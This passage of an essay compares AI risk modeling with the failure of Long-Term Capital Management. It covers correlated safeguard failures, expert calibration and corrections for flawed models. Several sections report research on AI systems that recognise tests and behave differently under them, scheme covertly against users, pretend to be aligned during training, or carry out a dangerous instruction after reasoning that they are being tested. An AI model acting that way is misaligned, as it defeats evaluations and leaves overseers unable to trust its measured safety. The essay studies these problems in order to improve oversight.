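Most other writing on AI risk uses Taleb's idea of the Black Swan without discussing Long-Term Capital Management. In the law review article *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that regulators should prepare for large, hard-to-predict harms from AI as well as those already visible. His examples of black swans are the 2008 recession, the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Taleb doesn't consider the first two black swans, and Kolt acknowledges this disagreement in the case of Covid. Hendrycks also cites Taleb in *Safety Engineering*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, and discusses how to reduce risks that nobody can foresee.

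Some researchers apply the idea to AI systems themselves. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) recommends testing systems on simulated extreme events, and notes that groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and Covid. *Position* (2025), a paper on making AI systems that benefit from shocks, defines a black swan more formally, as a case where a policy that is nearly optimal in the system's model of the world performs very differently in the real one. LTCM's portfolio in August 1998 would fit this definition. But these papers are about whether an AI system can handle surprises, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with whether people can judge how dangerous a technology is.

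Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, comes closer to MacKenzie's account of overlapping trades, although he bases his approach on the regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that current AI safety policies focus on one model or one laboratory at a time and miss risks that build up across all of them. For example, a method of bypassing one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before anyone can respond. Mehta proposes safety requirements that tighten as capabilities grow, just as international bank rules require more capital against riskier assets. Taleb blames an earlier version of those rules for spreading VaR, so work on AI governance now draws on both the bank rules and criticism of them.

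Commentators most recently invoked LTCM after Situational Awareness, a leveraged hedge fund investing in AI, suffered heavy losses in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who ran the fund, had become known for a 2024 series of essays, also called *Situational Awareness*, that predicted very rapid progress in AI. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes the fund's failure as a familiar problem, leverage on a concentrated and crowded trade, for which risk managers have had tools for fifty years. The comparison with LTCM is therefore sound. A forecaster who bets with borrowed money can be right about where a technology is going and still lose everything if prices fall before they rise. But a fall in share prices is not evidence about how dangerous AI systems are.

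### Does the argument also apply to predictions of doom?

Yudkowsky gives his own past forecast as an example of overconfidence. He once put a 90 percent chance on someone developing AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. In the chapter he calls this "complete gibberish" and wonders where he got the numbers. He also warns that knowing about research on overconfidence is dangerous, because people tend to use it only against their opponents.

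Yudkowsky's later statements can be examined in the same way. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his article in *Time*, which says that if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. The post objects that such scenarios depend on a chain of many assumptions: that superintelligence is possible, that it escapes human control, that it acts as an agent and that it decides to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky himself makes this point about detailed stories. He would answer that extinction can happen in many different ways, so refuting one scenario doesn't rule out the others. That reply is fair only if those ways don't all depend on the same few assumptions.

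The post is much weaker when it argues that forecasts should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. This repeats the turkey's mistake of treating past survival as evidence of safety. Any species able to consider the question has survived so far, so the record would look the same whether the danger was small or large.

Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022) makes a more personal version of the objection. The Future Fund, a charitable fund that planned to spend heavily on reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. The post observes that hardly anyone connected with the fund had foreseen the threat to the fund itself, and doubts that they could predict anything more complex and distant. The argument that uses LTCM against confident economists has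 the same form. Both arguments give good reason to put less trust in the people they criticize, but leave open whether what those people say about AI is true.

Overconfidence is therefore a problem for extreme probabilities in either direction. Reassurance and alarm may still deserve different treatment when someone has to act. Taleb's rule is that people need evidence of safety, not evidence of danger, just as nobody asks for proof that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette. Yudkowsky accepts a limit to this, writing that if the mere suggestion of an existential risk could shut down a project, scientists would stop making such suggestions. He admits that he does not know how to solve this problem.

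### What about trusting the experts?

The popular moral of LTCM, that clever people said the fund was safe and everyone believed them, is partly right. The President's Working Group found that the partners' reputation and record helped the fund borrow on generous terms while telling its lenders little about its overall risks. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, similarly concluded in a 1999 report that LTCM could build such large positions mainly because its creditors did not enforce their own standards for managing risk.

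MacKenzie interviewed many people in the markets and found hardly anyone who had called Long-Term Capital Management reckless before it failed. Taleb had warned about value-at-risk (VaR) models and people who made steady profits, but his warning was about the whole industry.

By contrast, many prominent AI researchers warn publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, as do people at the companies building it. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which lists risks including human extinction. The signatories hoped that guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public could reduce these risks enough, but wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. LTCM's staff published nothing comparable in 1997. Anyone who defers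 to AI experts will find them disagreeing publicly, and ignoring experts because of LTCM would mean ignoring these warnings too.

The employees' warnings are probably better evidence than the partners' confidence was, because they draw on experience inside the companies and go against the companies' commercial interest. But they are still expert judgments, with the calibration problems Yudkowsky describes, and outsiders cannot check much of the inside knowledge behind them. LTCM's lenders were in a similar position, because each bank knew its own trades with the fund and none knew the total. The banks could have asked for more information before lending, and they had enough bargaining power to get it.

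## Do AI risk models share the fund's weaknesses?

AI risk models share two of LTCM's weaknesses in a more severe form. Nobody has loss data on AI catastrophes, and most modelers treat the steps of a disaster as independent, though they probably are not. The modelers openly acknowledge both problems. Some AI systems can also tell when they are being tested, a problem LTCM did not face.

### How people model AI risk

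An AI risk model starts with scenarios, which are chains of events that lead from a hazard, such as an AI system that can write malicious software, to a harm, such as a long blackout. Analysts can work forward from the hazard with an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard might hold or fail. They can also work backward from the harm with a fault tree, which shows what combinations of failures would cause it. They then estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from SaferAI, argues that analysts need both scenarios and estimates, because they tend to put numbers on whatever is easy to measure if they have no scenarios, and they can't weigh one precaution against another without numbers.

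Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They first used threat reports, past attacks and expert review to estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They recorded this estimate in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Experts then judged how much an AI system with a given score on hacking benchmarks would help an attacker at each step. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation ran each scenario many times, drawing a new value for every uncertain quantity each time, to produce a range of possible damage.

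A capability test is only an input to such a model. It might show that an AI system can solve a certain hacking exercise, but not how many people would misuse that ability, against whom, or how much harm they would do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers look for enough evidence to support that claim, while risk modelers look for ways things could go wrong. Touzet and colleagues cite a warning from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. They want risk models to supply part of the evidence for safety cases, but they don't want safety cases to replace risk models.

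Touzet and colleagues also looked at how five industries, including finance, model risk. They regard expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the value-at-risk (VaR) level, as a much better measure of extreme losses than VaR itself. In the earlier example, a trade loses $150 in one month out of 120 and earns $1 in each of the others. A 99 percent VaR shows no loss, because the bad month has a probability of only 0.83 percent. Expected shortfall, averaged over the worst 1 percent of months, is about $125. Expected shortfall measures the right part of the distribution, but that part also has the least data, so someone who calculated it from five years without a bad month would again find no loss.

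The same paper warns about FAIR, a method that companies use to express cyber risk in money. Its users often assume that extreme losses are very rare (light tails) and that the factors behind a loss are independent. Both assumptions make the calculation easier but can make it understate large losses. LTCM's model had the same two faults, although it allowed for some correlation.

### No losses to learn from

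LTCM based its correlations on five years of prices, but AI catastrophes have no historical record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the problem this creates for testing the models. Engineers can check a flood model against past floods, but the disasters in AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them.

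The estimates therefore rest on judgment, with all the calibration problems that Yudkowsky describes. Structured methods help a little. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's reasons and revise their answers. The method reduces the influence of the most senior or most confident experts, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. Researchers can still test single links in a scenario, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novices with a hacking task.

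Few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons, so some researchers use language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to estimate the risk of AI systems by asking AI systems. A panel of such experts may also be less diverse than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for a portfolio of correlated trades, averaging three such forecasts would cut the typical error by only 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if the errors were independent. The models' forecasts are clearly not independent, but the correlation probably overstates how much they share blind spots, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

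Another problem is that modelers can work through only a few scenarios, and each one they omit counts as zero risk in the total. The workshop participants concluded that many current estimates may be lower bounds. LTCM's stress tests also omitted some scenarios.

AI modelers are better off than LTCM in one respect, because their data make false precision harder to justify. The fund had enough data to calculate precise-looking odds, including absurdly long odds against a loss like the one it suffered in August 1998. Modelers whose estimates come from a panel of experts who disagree can't honestly claim odds like that.

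### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each fail once in 100 cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million cases. But if a shared cause that occurs once in 1,000 cases defeats all three, they fail together about once in 1,000 cases, which is a thousand times as often.

The shared cause would be hard to notice because it accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures. The correlation between any two safeguards' failures is about 0.1, the same low figure that LTCM found between its trades.

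Dependence also matters in the chain of steps that leads to a disaster. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independent parameters, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. For an attack with five steps, experts might think it equally likely that AI gives the attacker a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance at each step. Multiplying the 30 percent average across the five steps gives a 0.24 percent chance of success. But if the same underlying ability determines every step, so that all five chances are 10 percent or all are 50 percent, the chance of success is 1.6 percent, more than six times higher. Modelers have a practical reason for ignoring dependence, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of them and there is little evidence on how any pair is related.

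Some AI safeguards could fail for the same reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. In the first, people rate a system's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. In the second, another AI system does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three. One is that a system learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.

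Other combinations of techniques appeared to share fewer weaknesses. One technique has two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and another changes a system's internal activity directly. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly threatens both is that a system may behave well in training but generalize from it in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique is vulnerable to deception and collusion. The analysis is a reasoned guess about which safeguards share weaknesses, and nobody has measured how often they fail together.

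Researchers have measured shared failures in software. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but would have reduced it to less than one if the failures had been independent.

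Using different AI models only partly protects against shared errors. Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved about 43 percent of the reliability gain expected if their failures were independent, and less than 30 percent when one model wrote them all. The problem may also be growing, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

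*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such results depend heavily on the baseline. If some questions are harder than others, models will tend to miss the same ones even if they share no particular flaw, and an analyst who allows for this can make the excess agreement almost disappear. This is a good reason to doubt explanations that attribute the agreement to similar training. But someone who relies on several safeguards still has a problem, because a case that is hard for all of them will get through regardless of why they all miss it. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures they observed to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

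### Imitation and feedback

AI developers who copy one another's methods become exposed to the same failures, as LTCM's imitators did. Dung and Mai find that the cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses, while techniques with fewer weaknesses tend to cost more or make systems less capable. Competition therefore pushes developers toward the same safeguards, much as profits drew funds into the same trades. But AI companies have no direct equivalent of the falling prices that spread losses from one fund to the next. The nearest equivalent is the reusable attack that Mehta warns about. Most current risk models don't cover it because they describe a single attack against defenses that do not change.

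The tests that supply much of the evidence about AI systems can change how those systems behave, which is a more troubling kind of feedback. LTCM's price data may have been unrepresentative, but bond prices did not become less volatile because someone was calculating a VaR. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that AI systems sometimes behave differently under test. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs that they recognized a test in about 26 percent of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, changed how much a model reasoned about being tested. Covert misbehavior rose when they suppressed this reasoning and fell when they added it.

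In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a system schemes against its users in 5 percent of tests, below a limit of 10 percent. If recognizing the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 5 percent figure more precise.

Newer evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested AI models on hazardous tasks, including controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39 percent of the others, but the suspicion did not seem to affect results systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the dangerous instruction. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no sign that it suspected a test, although a model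 can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

### Correcting for a flawed model

No model's estimate includes the chance that the model itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction:

P(harm) = P(model sound) × p + P(model flawed) × q

Here p is the model's own estimate of the chance of harm, and q is the chance of harm if the model is flawed. Suppose p is one in a billion, and P(model flawed) and q are both one in 1,000. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed.

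Retractions give some evidence of how often such mistakes occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They also discuss the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, which put the chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had run for five years. The report had counted past survival as evidence of safety, as Taleb's turkey did. The corrected risk was even lower, but nobody had known that in advance.

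Physicists have offered much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small is useful only as a sign that the physicist sees no way for the disaster to happen.

The value of q is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. One way to estimate it is to use a second model with different assumptions, which may still hold where the first model's fail. Another is to look at similar cases. For LTCM, someone could have looked at how leveraged traders fared in 1994. AI has no such record, so q depends on how dangerous people think the technology is before they see the model. They disagree widely, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should weigh warnings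 of disaster, observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

For this reason, the correction hardly affects today's AI estimates. A small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10 percent. The correction would matter a great deal if a developer claimed that its system's yearly risk of catastrophe was one in a million. A regulator who saw a 5 percent chance that the analysis was flawed, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it was, would put the risk at about one in 2,000. The correction also lowers extremely high estimates, such as 99 percent.

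People can also reduce q instead of just estimating it, as LTCM could have done by borrowing less.

### The case for modeling anyway

None of this shows that people would do better without models. A regulator who approves an AI system without calculating anything still believes the risk is low enough. The regulator may also be assuming that safeguards fail independently, or that a few quiet years are typical, but nobody else can see those assumptions to challenge them. LTCM's critics could identify its mistakes because the partners had put numbers on their correlations. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice.

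The best objection is that people trust numbers more than they should. Touzet and colleagues accept this and warn against giving figures extra weight just because they look precise. In finance, Danielsson's *Blame the models* (2008) found that even common value-at-risk (VaR) models gave very inconsistent forecasts. It concluded that such models suit small, frequent losses but not the events that threaten a whole financial system.

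Whether a risk model is good enough therefore depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different estimates of the total damage even though the same precaution would prevent most of it in both. A lower bound on risk can be good enough for choosing between precautions, but it can't show that a system is below a safety limit. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which regulators would compare developers' risk estimates with fixed limits before allowing a system to be used. Current risk models are not good enough for that if the limit is very low. Developers would also have a reason to keep adjusting a system until its measured risk fell below the limit. This would favor systems whose risk was underestimated, just as LTCM's reliance on one set of estimates favored trades that only looked safe.

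### What could make up for a weak model?

Safety margins are the simplest remedy, and LTCM had them. They only work when an estimate is roughly right, which it may not be if it leaves something out. In the example of the scheming AI system, the measured rate was half the permitted limit, but the true rate was two and a half times that limit.

Jorion warned that stress tests depend on people's imagination, and this is a bigger problem for AI. Nuclear regulators can work from a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, because engineers understand how reactors work. Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete list for AI systems, because people use them for almost everything and they sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted.

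Some industries impose requirements that apply however unlikely failure is estimated to be. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. It accepts only verifiable evidence, such as test results and records of materials, and excludes probability estimates because nobody can verify them. The program divides responsibility for design, materials and construction so that each group's work can be checked independently.

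Touzet and colleagues want similar requirements for the worst AI risks, which they argue must have a probability of zero. They concede that this is not yet possible. Engineers can calculate the strength of a hull from known physics, but developers train AI systems on data and cannot fully explain how the systems work. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Even a proof could not bring the risk to zero, because it might rest on a false assumption or, as Dung and Mai point out, too narrow a definition of safety. In the meantime, limits on what an AI system can do without human approval may be more practical. Like a cap on a fund's leverage, they reduce the damage when the risk model is wrong.

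Outside audits address a different problem, the modelers' interest in a reassuring answer. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a "red team" argue that the danger is real. At the workshop, some participants wanted developers to build the first risk models and outsiders to challenge them. The report warns against letting an organization audit a developer it also works for. Auditors also need somewhat independent methods. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that AI models used as judges favor models similar to themselves, so an AI auditor might miss the same flaws as the system it checks.

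An audit of LTCM could have added up the fund's own positions, but not those of the other firms that imitated it. To find weaknesses that several AI developers share, someone would have to compare their risk models. Workshop participants considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of many independent models. They also noted that governments have pressed the panel to be cautious, and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate would change.
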